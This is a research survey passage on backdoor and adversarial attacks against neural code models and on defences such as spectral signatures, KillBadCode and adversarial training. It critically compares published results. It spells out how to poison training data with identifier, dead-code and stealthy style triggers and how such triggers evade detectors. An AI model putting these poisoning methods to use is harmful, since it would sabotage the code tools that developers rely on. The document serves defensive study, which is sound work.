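# Defending neural code models against backdoor and adversarial attacks: unsolved problems and research directions

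## Code models and the two ways of attacking them

A code model is a neural network, usually a language model, that takes source code as input or produces it. Software teams use code models to flag defects, find duplicated code, search repositories, summarise functions, repair bugs and write programs. Attackers can make these models fail in two ways. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training so that it behaves normally except when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and edits its input code to cause an error, without changing what the program does.

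*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun et al., 2024) dates the first work on the security of code models to 2018. Work on backdoors followed two years later, when Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi planted them in models that predict a method's name from its body, and then tried to remove them (*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, 2020).

### What the models do

Formally a code model is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from inputs to outputs, and the tasks differ mostly in what $\mathcal{Y}$ is.

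Classifiers output a label. In defect detection, they label a function as flawed or not. Devign, a common dataset for this task, takes its functions from large C projects such as the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, with 21,000 for training and 2,700 for testing. In clone detection, classifiers label a pair of code fragments as duplicates or not. Search models rank stored snippets by how well they match a question in plain English. Generators output text or code, such as the rest of a line, a summary, a repaired function, or a whole program from a description.

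An attacker's goal depends on the kind of model. The attacker may want a classifier to let a vulnerable function through review, a search model to rank an insecure snippet higher, or a generator to insert an insecure line in a developer's editor.

Most of the evidence concerns small, older models. In Chen and colleagues' tally of attacked or defended models, CodeBERT, a code-reading model from 2020, appears in 24 studies and GPT-4 in one. Researchers still need to show that defences that work on CodeBERT also work on the systems people now use to write software.

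### Backdoor attacks

Suppose a company trains a defect detector on 21,000 public functions. An attacker has planted 210 of them. Each contains a real defect, is labeled "non-defective", and has a variable whose name ends in `_qv`. These 210 functions are poisoned examples, their share of the training set (1%) is the poisoning rate, and `_qv` is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. Nothing else in the 210 functions predicts their label as well as `_qv` does, so the model learns to associate `_qv` with "non-defective". The company tests the detector on ordinary code, which never contains `_qv`, and gets the accuracy it expected. Later the attacker submits a function with a memory bug and a variable called `len_qv`, and the detector labels it "non-defective".

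The company's test measured clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. A good backdoor barely moves it.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define a backdoor as a pair of functions. A trigger operation $t$ turns an input $x$ into a slightly different $t(x)$, and a target operation $r$ turns the correct output $y$ into the one the attacker wants. Poisoned training data mixes ordinary pairs $(x, y)$ with pairs $(t(x), r(y))$. In the example above, $t$ renames a variable and $r$ sends every label to "non-defective", but $r$ can also depend on $y$. They give the example of a summarising model that adds "This method is thread safe" before its usual description, which is harder to notice because the rest of the output is right.

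Their triggers were dead code, meaning statements that never run or don't affect the program's result. Later attacks hide the trigger in identifiers, the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and types. The trigger can also be a change to the program's text that leaves its behaviour the same. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) deals with triggers of this kind, called semantics-preserving transformations.

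The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{C \mid M'(C') = y_{\text{target}} \,\wedge\, M(C) \neq y_{\text{target}}\}|}{|\{C\}|}$$

where $M$ is a clean model, $M'$ the backdoored one, $C$ a clean input and $C'$ the same input with the trigger added. The second condition throws out inputs that a clean model would have sent to the target anyway. Say the test set has 100 functions, a clean detector already calls 30 of them non-defective, and the trigger flips 63 of the other 70. The ASR is then 63%. Papers disagree about which inputs belong in this count, so their figures are not always comparable. For search models, researchers instead report the average normalized rank: the attacked snippet's position divided by the length of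 the list, averaged over queries, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

### Adversarial attacks

Han, Song and colleagues (2026) open *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* with a function called `av_fft_init`, which sets up a Fourier transform. The function allocates a structure and passes it to an initialising routine with two parameters, `nbits` and `inverse`. If that routine fails, the function frees the structure but still returns the pointer to it. According to Han and colleagues, the function may therefore return a dangling pointer, one that refers to memory already freed. CodeBERT, fine-tuned for defect detection, outputs "Yes" for the original function but "No" when `nbits` is renamed to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState` throughout.

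The renamed function computes exactly what the original did, so if the defect was there before, it is there still. (One could quarrel with the label. In FFmpeg the freeing routine also sets the pointer to null, which would make the returned value null rather than dangling. The example survives this, since no correct answer to "is this function defective?" can depend on what its parameters are called.)

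Nobody planted `mp3` or `CPUArchState` in the training data. An attacker searches for names that happen to mislead this model on this function, and usually has to search again for the next one, whereas a planted trigger works on almost any input. The edited input is an adversarial example. Han and colleagues formalise it with a mask $m$ that has a 1 at every token that is part of an identifier and a 0 elsewhere:

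$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + \mathcal{A}(m \odot x), \qquad f(x') \neq c$$

Here $c$ is the correct label, $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's renaming, which must rename every occurrence of a name in the same way. Everything outside the mask stays the same. This definition covers only renaming, but many attacks also insert dead code or restructure loops.

A model trained on clean data can still have a trigger-like weakness that affects many inputs, even though nobody planted it. Researchers call this a natural backdoor, and it falls between the two kinds of attack.

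### What the attacker knows and controls

A defence makes sense only against a stated threat model, an assumption about what the attacker knows and can change. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorts poisoning attacks by threat model. The table lists these categories alongside the usual division of adversarial attacks into white-box and black-box.

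| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Before training | A small part of the training data | Nothing about the model or its task |
| Model poisoning at pre-training | While someone builds a base model for others to adapt | Data and training process | The model, but not the later task |
| Model poisoning at fine-tuning | While someone adapts a model to a task | Data and training process | The model and the task |
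| Prompt-instruction poisoning | When a large model runs with third-party instructions | The instructions | Nothing about the model's insides |
| White-box adversarial attack | After training | The input | The weights, to compute gradients |
| Black-box adversarial attack | After training | The input | Only the outputs to its queries |

Research has concentrated on the weaker attackers, which is probably the right focus. Of the 16 backdoor papers that Chen and colleagues found, 13 study data poisoning and 4 study model poisoning (one studies both). Of 40 adversarial papers, 33 study black-box attacks.

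The experiments are less realistic about how much data an attacker can poison. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who only seeds public repositories should not count on poisoning more than 5% of a training set, and they criticise well-known experiments that used 5 to 20%. A high rate may overstate how well the attack works, and also how well a detector works, because poison at 10% leaves a larger statistical trace than poison at 1%.

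### Why defences for images and prose transfer badly

Researchers developed many of these defences for image classifiers or for ordinary text, and code breaks their assumptions in several places.

Pixel values vary continuously, so a defender can add faint noise to a photograph, and a gradient shows which small change hurts the model most. Code is made of discrete tokens, and no name lies halfway between `nbits` and `mp3`. Any change the defender makes must also leave code that compiles. Han and colleagues show that random edits to arbitrary tokens of a short C function mangle keywords and brackets, so the function is no longer valid C. The function still compiles when the edits are confined to identifiers.

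Filters built for prose have a similar problem. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that write hardware code, cites ONION as a representative filter, which uses a language model to find suspicious words and deletes them. A sentence usually still makes sense with a word missing, but code often no longer parses when a variable is deleted from an expression. An unusual word is also a less reliable sign of an attack in code, because programmers routinely invent names. For example, `CPUArchState` looks normal in a C project.

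Then there is the sheer number of ways to write the same program. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, list 16 common rewriting rules, among them renaming, swapping the branches of an `if`, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and replacing `a > b` with `b < a`. An attacker can combine them. A defender who trains the model to ignore some of them has said nothing about the rest. (A few of the rules are only roughly equivalences: widening `float` to `double` can change how a result rounds.)

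Compilers cannot be relied on to remove triggers hidden in dead code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give the example of the condition `sin(x) < -2`, which is always false. The clang/LLVM compiler cannot determine this even at its highest optimisation level, so it keeps the code that the condition guards. The Java verifier JBMC, a much heavier tool, also fails to prove it. They also had to rework a detector of poisoned images before it could separate poisoned code from clean code. The detector's original evaluation assumed that the defender knows the attacker's target label, and the detector read the image's representation from the network's second-to-last layer. A code model may output a sentence instead of a label, and it has no equally obvious layer to read.

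Code gives defenders some advantages. Software can parse it, rename its variables consistently, compile it and run it, and none of these operations has a counterpart for photographs. Several of the better defences for code build on them.

### Where a defender can act

Before training, a defender can look for poisoned examples and remove them. This requires access to the data and often a lot of computation, because several detectors first train a model on the suspect data, look for outliers in its internal representations, and then retrain on what is left. Detectors can also flag clean items by mistake, and the share of clean items they flag is the false positive rate. At a rate of 10%, a defender with a million clean files would lose 100,000 of them.

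During training, a defender can change the procedure so that the model learns triggers less easily, or add adversarial examples with their correct labels so that the model learns to ignore renaming. Only someone who runs the training can use these defenses.

A team that downloads a trained model has the weights but has probably never seen the training data. It can look for a backdoor using trigger inversion, a search for the input pattern that most strongly pushes the model towards a given output. If the team finds a backdoor, it can apply unlearning, which is further training that removes one behaviour while keeping the rest.

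Someone who rents a model through an interface can only send queries, so their defenses have to work on the input. They can screen it for triggers, apply normalization (rewriting code into a standard form so that names and style carry less information), or query the model on many variants and compare the outputs. Randomized smoothing is an example of the last approach. It takes the majority answer over random variants and can come with a certified radius, a number of changes within which the prediction provably stays the same. Some of these methods need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final label.

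A defense at one of these positions cannot replace a defense at another. Filtering the training data does not help a team whose base model was already poisoned when they obtained it, and it does not stop adversarial examples, which require no change to the training data.

### Many attacks, few defences

Chen and colleagues searched six databases for work published between 2018 and August 2024, started from 12,142 papers, and kept 68. Of these, 56 propose attacks and 13 propose defences; some propose both.

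| | Attack papers | Defence papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | 16 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 40 | 9 |

Of the four backdoor defences, two act before training, one during it and one after. The count of thirteen may be generous, since one of the adversarial defences, SVEN, steers a code generator towards secure output, which is a defence only in a looser sense.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers is a crude measure, because one good defence can stop ten attacks and it is easier to show that a model is vulnerable than that it no longer is. Research on AI agents has a similar imbalance. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper among 85 papers, compared with about 4.3 for code models. Still, the literature contained only one in-training defence in 2024, so nobody could have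 said then how well such defences work in general.

Chen and colleagues name five challenges for defenders:

1. Backdoor defences damage what they protect. Detectors that hunt for outliers often flag many clean examples and struggle with triggers hidden in names or adapted to each example. Methods that repair a finished model cost more as models grow, and can lower its ordinary performance.
2. Adversarial training has the same trouble in another form, since gains in robustness often come with a loss of normal accuracy. Methods that avoid the loss tend to need more computing.
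3. Most defences cover one stage. Combining protection before, during and after training looks promising, but the overheads add up.
4. Researchers do not understand well why a triggered input ends up at the target output, and so they tend to patch attacks after the fact.
5. New threats keep appearing, such as leaks of private training data and attacks that reveal whether a given file was in the training set.

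The first two have the most evidence. The fourth is more of a hope. Chen and colleagues expect that a thorough understanding of code models would let defences at least keep pace with attacks, but they concede that it would also help attackers choose better triggers.

The number of defences has grown since. Pan and colleagues, writing in Chinese in April 2026, list 29: eight based on adversarial training, ten against backdoors, five that use distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs) and six that inspect data. Twelve of the 29 protect malware or intrusion detectors, which Chen and colleagues' thirteen do not include, so it is fairer to compare 17 with 13, although the two groups selected papers differently. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tests KillBadCode and CodePurify, two backdoor defences missing from the 2024 review, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code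 Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the outlier method that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted. The 2024 review found only one backdoor defence for models that write code, but there are now more, including *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). New attacks have also appeared, so the longer list of defences does not by itself mean that the gap has narrowed.

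## Finding poisoned examples before training

A team screening its training data doesn't know the trigger, the poisoning rate or the output the attacker wants, so its detector has to rely on side effects of the poisoning. Researchers have mostly used two: a model trained on the suspect data tends to represent poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and an inserted trigger tends to make code less predictable.

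### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues devised spectral signatures for images in 2018, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to code. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Run each example $x_i$ through the model and record an internal vector $R(x_i)$ of $d$ numbers, called its representation.
3. Compute the mean representation $\hat{R}$, subtract it from every vector, and stack the results as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $M$.
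4. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, $s(x_i) = ((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v)^2$.
6. Delete the highest-scoring $1.5\epsilon$ of the data, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed poisoning rate, and train a new model on the rest.

The defender first trains a backdoored model on purpose and uses it to find the poisoned examples. The model can react to the trigger only if its internal vectors encode the trigger somewhere, so the poisoned examples have something in common in those vectors.

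In a toy case, each of 1,000 functions is represented by two numbers. The first is +1 or −1, depending on an ordinary property such as whether the function is long. The second is 10 for poisoned functions and 0 for clean ones. If 50 functions are poisoned, the second number has a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 4.75$, against 1 for the first, so $v$ points along the second. Poisoned functions then score 90.25 and clean ones 0.25. Deleting the 75 highest-scoring functions removes all 50 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones.

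If only 10 functions are poisoned, the variance of the second number drops to 0.99, just below that of the first, so $v$ points along length. Every function then scores 1, and the detector can't tell the poisoned functions from the clean ones.

More singular vectors fix this. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi put the top $k$ of them in a matrix $V$ and use the score

$$s(x_i) = \lVert (R(x_i) - \hat{R})\,V^{\top} \rVert_2$$

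With $k = 2$, the clean functions in the toy case score about 1 and the poisoned ones about 10. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give a different reason for needing several vectors. Dead code changes a program's structure, unlike the single pixels or small shapes used as image triggers, so its trace may spread over many dimensions. In several of their experiments, recall (the share of poisoned examples the detector catches) was low at $k = 1$ and rose a lot, though not steadily, with more vectors. They chose $k = 10$.

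They also had to find the right vector to record. Token counts and the model's input embeddings did not separate poisoned from clean code at all. The encoder's final state worked well for a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens. It failed for code2seq, which reads paths through a program's syntax tree, probably because code2seq's encoder output is an average over all the paths. For code2seq, they instead used the context vectors, the weighted mixtures from which the model produces each output word, and scored each function by its most suspicious context vector.

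The detector worked well at a 5% poisoning rate but inconsistently at 1%. When the triggers were dead code drawn at random from a small grammar, it caught only 3.9% of the poisoned examples in a Java dataset at the 1% rate, and the backdoor still worked on 97.6% of triggered inputs after retraining. At 5%, it caught 99.9%, and retraining removed the backdoor. High recall did not always prevent the attack, however. On code2seq, the detector caught 96% of the same kind of poison, but the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time. The training set had about 490,000 functions, so the 4% it missed amounted to roughly a thousand poisoned examples.

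### How much depends on the settings

Most later studies used ten singular vectors and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues tested these settings in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They created nine attacks on a Python summarisation dataset by combining three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They ran 28 configurations of the defence against each attack, varying the number of vectors (1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). They retrained after each removal and measured the attack success rate.

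The usual settings already brought the ASR to zero in four of the nine attacks, including all three at 1%. In the other five the best configuration did better, sometimes by a lot. Against random dead code at 5%, the ASR was 100% with the usual settings and 4.3% with the best ones. At 10%, nothing worked against the same trigger, and the best configuration left an ASR of 99%. (Le and colleagues count six improved cases, with an average gain of 41.67 percentage points. Their table shows five, for which the average gain is 50.)

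These "best" settings can be identified only in hindsight, since a defender cannot measure the ASR of a trigger they haven't found. A usable rule has to come from patterns across the settings. At a 1% poisoning rate, configurations with ten or more vectors left an average ASR of 10.8%, against 97.8% for those with one to three, as the toy case would suggest. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences (6 points and 1.5 points) are smaller than the confidence intervals, so the evidence for using fewer vectors at these higher rates is weak.

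A defender still has to guess whether the poisoning rate is high or low. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the trained model's test score with published results. When they poisoned 10% of both the training and test data, the summarisation score rose from 17.7 to about 26, which should make a defender suspicious. At 1%, the score barely changed. If the score looks normal, they suggest that the defender assume a low rate and use many vectors. The check works only if the attacker also poisoned the test data.

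Retraining for every configuration is expensive (the study took 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs), so researchers often rank configurations by recall instead. Le and colleagues found that recall correlates only weakly with how well the defence turns out, with a rank correlation of 0.311. The share of kept examples that are clean, known as the negative predictive value or NPV, does much better at 0.761. If $r$ is recall and $q$ the share of data removed, then

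$$\mathrm{NPV} = 1 - \frac{\epsilon(1 - r)}{1 - q}$$

At a fixed poisoning rate and removal share, NPV therefore gives the same information as recall, so its advantage must come from comparisons in which those two vary. Computing NPV also requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so it helps researchers and defenders who plant their own test poison, but not someone with an unlabelled dataset. Nor is NPV fully reliable, since two configurations on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, both had an NPV of 99.9568% against random dead code, but the ASR was 100% for one and 50% for the other.

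When the detector used CodeBERT's representations, the poisoned functions it missed were longer and had more branches than those it caught, while with CodeT5's they were shorter and simpler. The representations seem to carry a lot of information about length and complexity, which can make the trigger hard to detect.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also uses the internal activations of a model trained on the suspect data, but the defender looks for a separate group of examples rather than a direction. The defender takes all examples with the same label, splits their activations into two clusters with k-means, and deletes the examples in one cluster if it is small enough. The reasoning is that the model labels a clean function "non-defective" because of what the function does, and a poisoned one because of the trigger, so the two should produce different activations.

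K-means always returns two clusters, even when the data doesn't contain two groups. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, tested the method on a defect-detection dataset under five attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. On average it flagged 27% of the poisoned examples and 26% of the clean ones, about as well as picking examples at random.

### CodeDetector

The next two detectors look for the trigger itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, proposed CodeDetector, which first trains a model on the suspect data and then asks which tokens influence its predictions most. It measures influence with integrated gradients. This technique moves the input gradually from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real code $x$ and adds up how strongly each token's embedding pushes the output $f$ on the way:

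$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A token can be influential without being a trigger. For example, `free` should affect a defect detector's predictions. To identify triggers, CodeDetector inserts each influential token into clean test examples. If the model's performance falls by more than a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.3, CodeDetector treats the token as a trigger and deletes every training example that contains it.

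This can work when the trigger is one token. Sun and colleagues show why it fails for longer triggers. They backdoored a clone detector, using a dead-code statement of more than a dozen tokens as the trigger. Inserting the whole statement reduced the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) to zero, but the most damaging single token lowered it by only 0.01, which is too little for any sensible threshold to catch.

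It is unclear how well CodeDetector works overall. Li and colleagues tested it on defect detection, clone detection and code repair, but did not release their code. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by largely the same group as Sun's, tests a rebuilt version and reports recall between 0% and 3.33%. These figures are somewhat suspect, because the range of false positive rates given for CodeDetector in code search, 1.11% to 20.31%, is exactly the range the paper's results table gives for a different detector, and several other figures match in the same way. The group also rebuilt CodeDetector without help from Li and colleagues, who did not reply to its request.

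### KillBadCode

Sun and colleagues' detector, KillBadCode, does not need a backdoored model. It relies on the observation that programmers write repetitive code, so even a crude statistical model can predict much of it. A trigger inserted by an attacker should be harder to predict than the code around it, and deleting it should make the remaining code easier to predict.

The crude model here is a 4-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the three before it. KillBadCode trains it on about 2,000 snippets that the defender trusts. It then goes through the suspect data, deletes one token at a time from each snippet $s$, and checks whether the cross-entropy $H$, a measure of how badly the model predicts the code, goes down. For each distinct token $t$ it adds up the improvements over the whole dataset:

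$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\, s_i = t} \max\bigl(0,\; H(s) - H(s_{-i})\bigr)$$

Here $s_{-i}$ is the snippet without its $i$-th token. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers and deletes every example that contains one. It deletes whole examples because removing only the trigger would leave the attacker's false label in place.

The summation distinguishes KillBadCode from ONION, the filter for prose, which judges each text separately. Within one snippet, an innocent token such as `hex` can look stranger than the planted token `rb`. Over thousands of snippets the planted token pulls ahead. Sun and colleagues adapted ONION to training data for comparison and averaged the results over five attacks per task, all at a 1% poisoning rate:

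| Task | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION | KillBadCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect detection | 26% / 13% | 27% / 26% | 25% / 69% | 100% / 10% |
| Clone detection | 1% / 3% | 23% / 34% | 26% / 63% | 100% / 9% |
| Code search | 7% / 9% | 17% / 27% | 43% / 80% | 100% / 6% |
| Code repair | 1% / 3% | 55% / 31% | 32% / 74% | 100% / 2% |

Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate. Where the false positive rate is higher than recall, deleting the same number of examples at random would have worked better than using the detector. This happened with spectral signatures on three of the four tasks, a very different result from what Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi measured on older models. Different settings may explain part of the gap.

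KillBadCode found every poisoned example in all 20 scenarios. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.53% to 23.43% and was highest when the attacker had replaced whole variable names. (The paper gives an average of 8.30%, but the 20 values in its table average 6.8%.) It took between 5 and 43 minutes, while spectral signatures took up to a day. After cleaning, the ASR on defect detection fell from 99% to 34%, and accuracy hardly changed. A model that was never poisoned makes the same mistake 31% of the time.

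In code repair, a successful attack makes the model output a specific malicious program. After cleaning, one of the five attacks still had an ASR of 15%. A model that had never seen that program would be unlikely to produce it, so some poisoned examples probably survived the cleaning, which would mean recall was not perfect.

The method is also more fragile than the table suggests:

- It depends on how software splits code into tokens. With CodeBERT's tokenizer in place of Code Llama's, recall on defect detection fell from 100% to 8%, because the trigger no longer appeared as a token of its own.
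- It needs a weak language model. Replacing the 4-gram model with CodeBERT raised the false positive rate in one test from 4% to 65%, and Code Llama raised it to 93%. Larger models use the wider context and aren't thrown by one odd token.
- The trusted snippets must really be clean. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of them, which would be ten snippets out of 2,000, and recall collapsed from 100% to 0.11%. Once the model has seen the trigger, the trigger no longer surprises it.
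- It always picks ten tokens. Given a clean dataset, it would still delete every example containing the ten strangest ones, so it cannot tell a defender that nothing is wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested attackers who know about the defence. When the attacker chose triggers to look predictable in context, average recall stayed around 95%. They also tried a very common token, `get`, which occurs in 61% of the Python functions in their code-search data. They found that it made a poor trigger because the model also sees it in so many ordinary examples. That argument is fairly strong for single tokens, but context-aware statements written by a language model are harder to handle. Yuan and colleagues report 94% recall against them, but with a false positive rate of 23.5%.

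Their follow-up adds two filters to avoid discarding clean examples. The first keeps a token on the suspect list only if it occurs disproportionately under one label. The second flags an example only if the token can be removed without changing the example's meaning, as `rb` can from `get_credential_rb`. They report fewer false positives with both filters.

### Why most flagged examples are clean

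Because poison is rare, a detector with a 10% false positive rate can flag many more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 900 poisoned examples and 9,900 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
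| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,800 flagged examples are poisoned. In other words the detector's precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, is 8.3%. With poisoning rate $\epsilon$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\epsilon r}{\epsilon r + (1 - \epsilon) f}$$

Even a detector with perfect recall needs a false positive rate of about 1% before half of what it flags is poison.

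This can be hard to see in published figures. Sun and colleagues report 96.42% precision for KillBadCode in one defect-detection scenario, with 100% recall and a 3.81% false positive rate. Those numbers are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. At the experiment's actual poisoning rate of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 21%. Le and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flagged examples that are clean. By that definition, the 10% rate in the table above would be 92%, so their figures cannot be compared with those in other papers.

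If the defender deletes the 9,900 clean examples that were flagged, the loss may not matter much, since 89,100 clean ones remain. But the losses aren't random. KillBadCode deletes every function that contains a given token, so a false alarm could remove most of the examples that use a particular library. The defender could instead review the flagged examples by hand, but that means reading twelve functions to find one poisoned one.

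Sun and colleagues propose rechecking the flagged examples with a model trained on the cleaned data and restoring those whose given label matches the model's prediction. This should work where the model is accurate, as in clone detection, but their defect detectors are right only about 62% of the time. If that accuracy holds for the flagged examples too, the predictions would match about 38% of the attacker's false labels, and about 340 of the 900 poisoned functions would return to the training data.

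The 100 poisoned examples that the detector missed are probably the bigger problem. They make up 0.11% of the kept data, and *Backdoors in Code Summarizers How Bad Is It* (2025) describes a backdoor planted with only 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451, or about 0.004%. Removing 90% of the poisoned examples may therefore not prevent the backdoor.

### Triggers made of ordinary style

All of these detectors benefited from the attacker having inserted something foreign into the code. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (December 2025), Ye, Li and colleagues studied attacks that add nothing. The trigger is a legitimate but uncommon coding style, and the attacker rewrites existing code to match it, for example by using a different form of loop.

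Ye and colleagues ran four detectors on poisoned data: spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer methods, BadActs and DAN, which also look for unusual internal activations. At a 10% poisoning rate, the detectors caught an average of 18% of the style-poisoned examples with CodeT5 and 21% with StarCoder. For three attacks with inserted triggers, the averages were between 52% and 66%.

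So the gap is 33 to 48 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, a detection rate "over 25.13%" lower, but its results section reports 25.13% as the detection rate itself in tests on CodeBERT, so it is safer not to rely on that figure. On StarCoder, the two newer detectors did worse than chance. BadActs flagged 2.4% of the poisoned examples and 4.7% of the clean ones.

People did better than that, though not well. Two groups of ten participants with a computer-science background looked for poisoned code and decided by majority vote. They found 92% and 100% of the examples with dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with style triggers.

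These stealthier triggers can be less effective when fewer examples are poisoned. On CodeBERT, style triggers reached an ASR above 93% on four tasks at a 5% poisoning rate. At 1%, their ASR for defect detection was 70%, compared with 88% or more for inserted triggers. The style also has to be rare. When Ye and colleagues used styles that already occurred in 60% of clean examples, the average ASR fell below 50%.

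If detection fails, a defender can rewrite the training data so that every example has the same style. This worked when the defender happened to standardise the feature the attacker had used, cutting the attack success rate from 89% to 7% at a 5% poisoning rate. Standardising a different feature had no effect. Choosing the attacker's style as the standard raised the attack success rate to 99%. This is puzzling because a feature shared by every training example shouldn't predict any label.

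A language model can rewrite code without a list of features to standardise. Ye and colleagues gave ten models 100 poisoned examples of each kind of attack. On average, the rewriting destroyed 63% of the style triggers and 97% of the inserted ones. The figure for style triggers ranged from 48% to 77% across models, and model size didn't predict it well. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may well do better, especially with explicit instructions about style, but rewriting millions of files would still be expensive. Rewriting code at inference is a separate defence with its own drawbacks.

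### What a detector could still use

Even if a trigger looks ordinary, it has to be correlated with the attacker's target output in the training data for the model to learn the association. A defender can look for this correlation by counting how often particular features and outputs occur together.

The defect detector described earlier has 21,000 training functions, 210 of them poisoned and labelled "non-defective". Suppose that half of the clean functions also have that label, and that the trigger is a style that occurs naturally in 2% of clean functions. The dataset then has about 626 functions in this style, of which 418 are labelled "non-defective", when about 313 would be expected by chance. That excess is more than eight standard deviations. If the style occurs naturally in 20% of clean functions, the excess is still about 105, but among 4,368 functions, which is only three standard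 deviations. A scan of several hundred patterns could find an excess that large by chance. Rare styles make strong triggers, so attackers have a reason to choose the styles that are easiest to detect by counting labels.

Yuan and colleagues already apply a test of this kind to tokens, and extending it to syntax seems feasible. Ye and colleagues describe 25 style patterns, which makes 300 possible pairs, and a parser can count those with little computation. The defender must think of a pattern beforehand to detect it, however, and Ye and colleagues name several kinds of unusual code that their list leaves out. The test will also flag innocent correlations, because projects differ in both house style and defect rate. Comparing functions within the same project would remove some of these, but nobody seems to have tested such a detector on style triggers.

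Poisoned examples may also stand out by how quickly a model learns them. Ye and colleagues measured how fast the loss on triggered examples fell over the first few epochs of training and found that it predicted the final ASR well, with correlations of 0.84 for clone detection and 0.79 for defect detection. They used this measure to choose triggers, but a defender could use it to find groups of examples that the model learns suspiciously fast and inspect them, though these would also include duplicated and trivial code.

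Ye and colleagues also recommend checking where code came from. Poisoned examples have to enter the dataset through someone's repositories or contributions, and a few new accounts whose code shares the same odd style would stand out even if no single function looked suspicious. Many training sets do not record where their code came from.

Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) instead trained a classifier on known attacks in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*. Their detector was 93.5% accurate on attacks it had seen. When tested on an attack left out of training, it stayed above 92% accuracy for three of the four attacks but fell to 60.9% for the other. Most of their "poisoned" examples came from tools that make adversarial examples by renaming identifiers, so the results are weak evidence that the detector can find planted triggers and no evidence that it can find style-based ones.

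For models that write code, defenders may not even be able to rely on rarity to find triggers. Rubel and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who choose a pattern already present in their victims' files, such as an import statement or a licence text, so that the trigger determines whose code the model will sabotage. Such a trigger looks normal, and KillBadCode does not handle triggers in comments, where licence texts usually appear. Defenders can still look directly for the output that the poisoned examples teach, such as an insecure call.

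## Training a model to resist attack

A team that trains its own model can change the training process as well as filter the data. The usual defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the model trains on edited code paired with its correct label. The team can also defend against backdoors by changing the loss, the formula that measures the model's errors during training, so that the model learns triggers less easily.

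### Why the worst edit is hard to find

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\tau \in T_k} L(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\, y)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of at most $k$ semantics-preserving transformations, and $T_k$ is the set of sequences the defender wants to resist. In 2020, *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev) and *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues) brought this objective to code.

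For the function `av_fft_init` from earlier, an inner search tries renamings and finds that `mp3` and `CPUArchState` raise the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the renamed function correctly. The weights have changed by the time training returns to this function, so the search has to start again.

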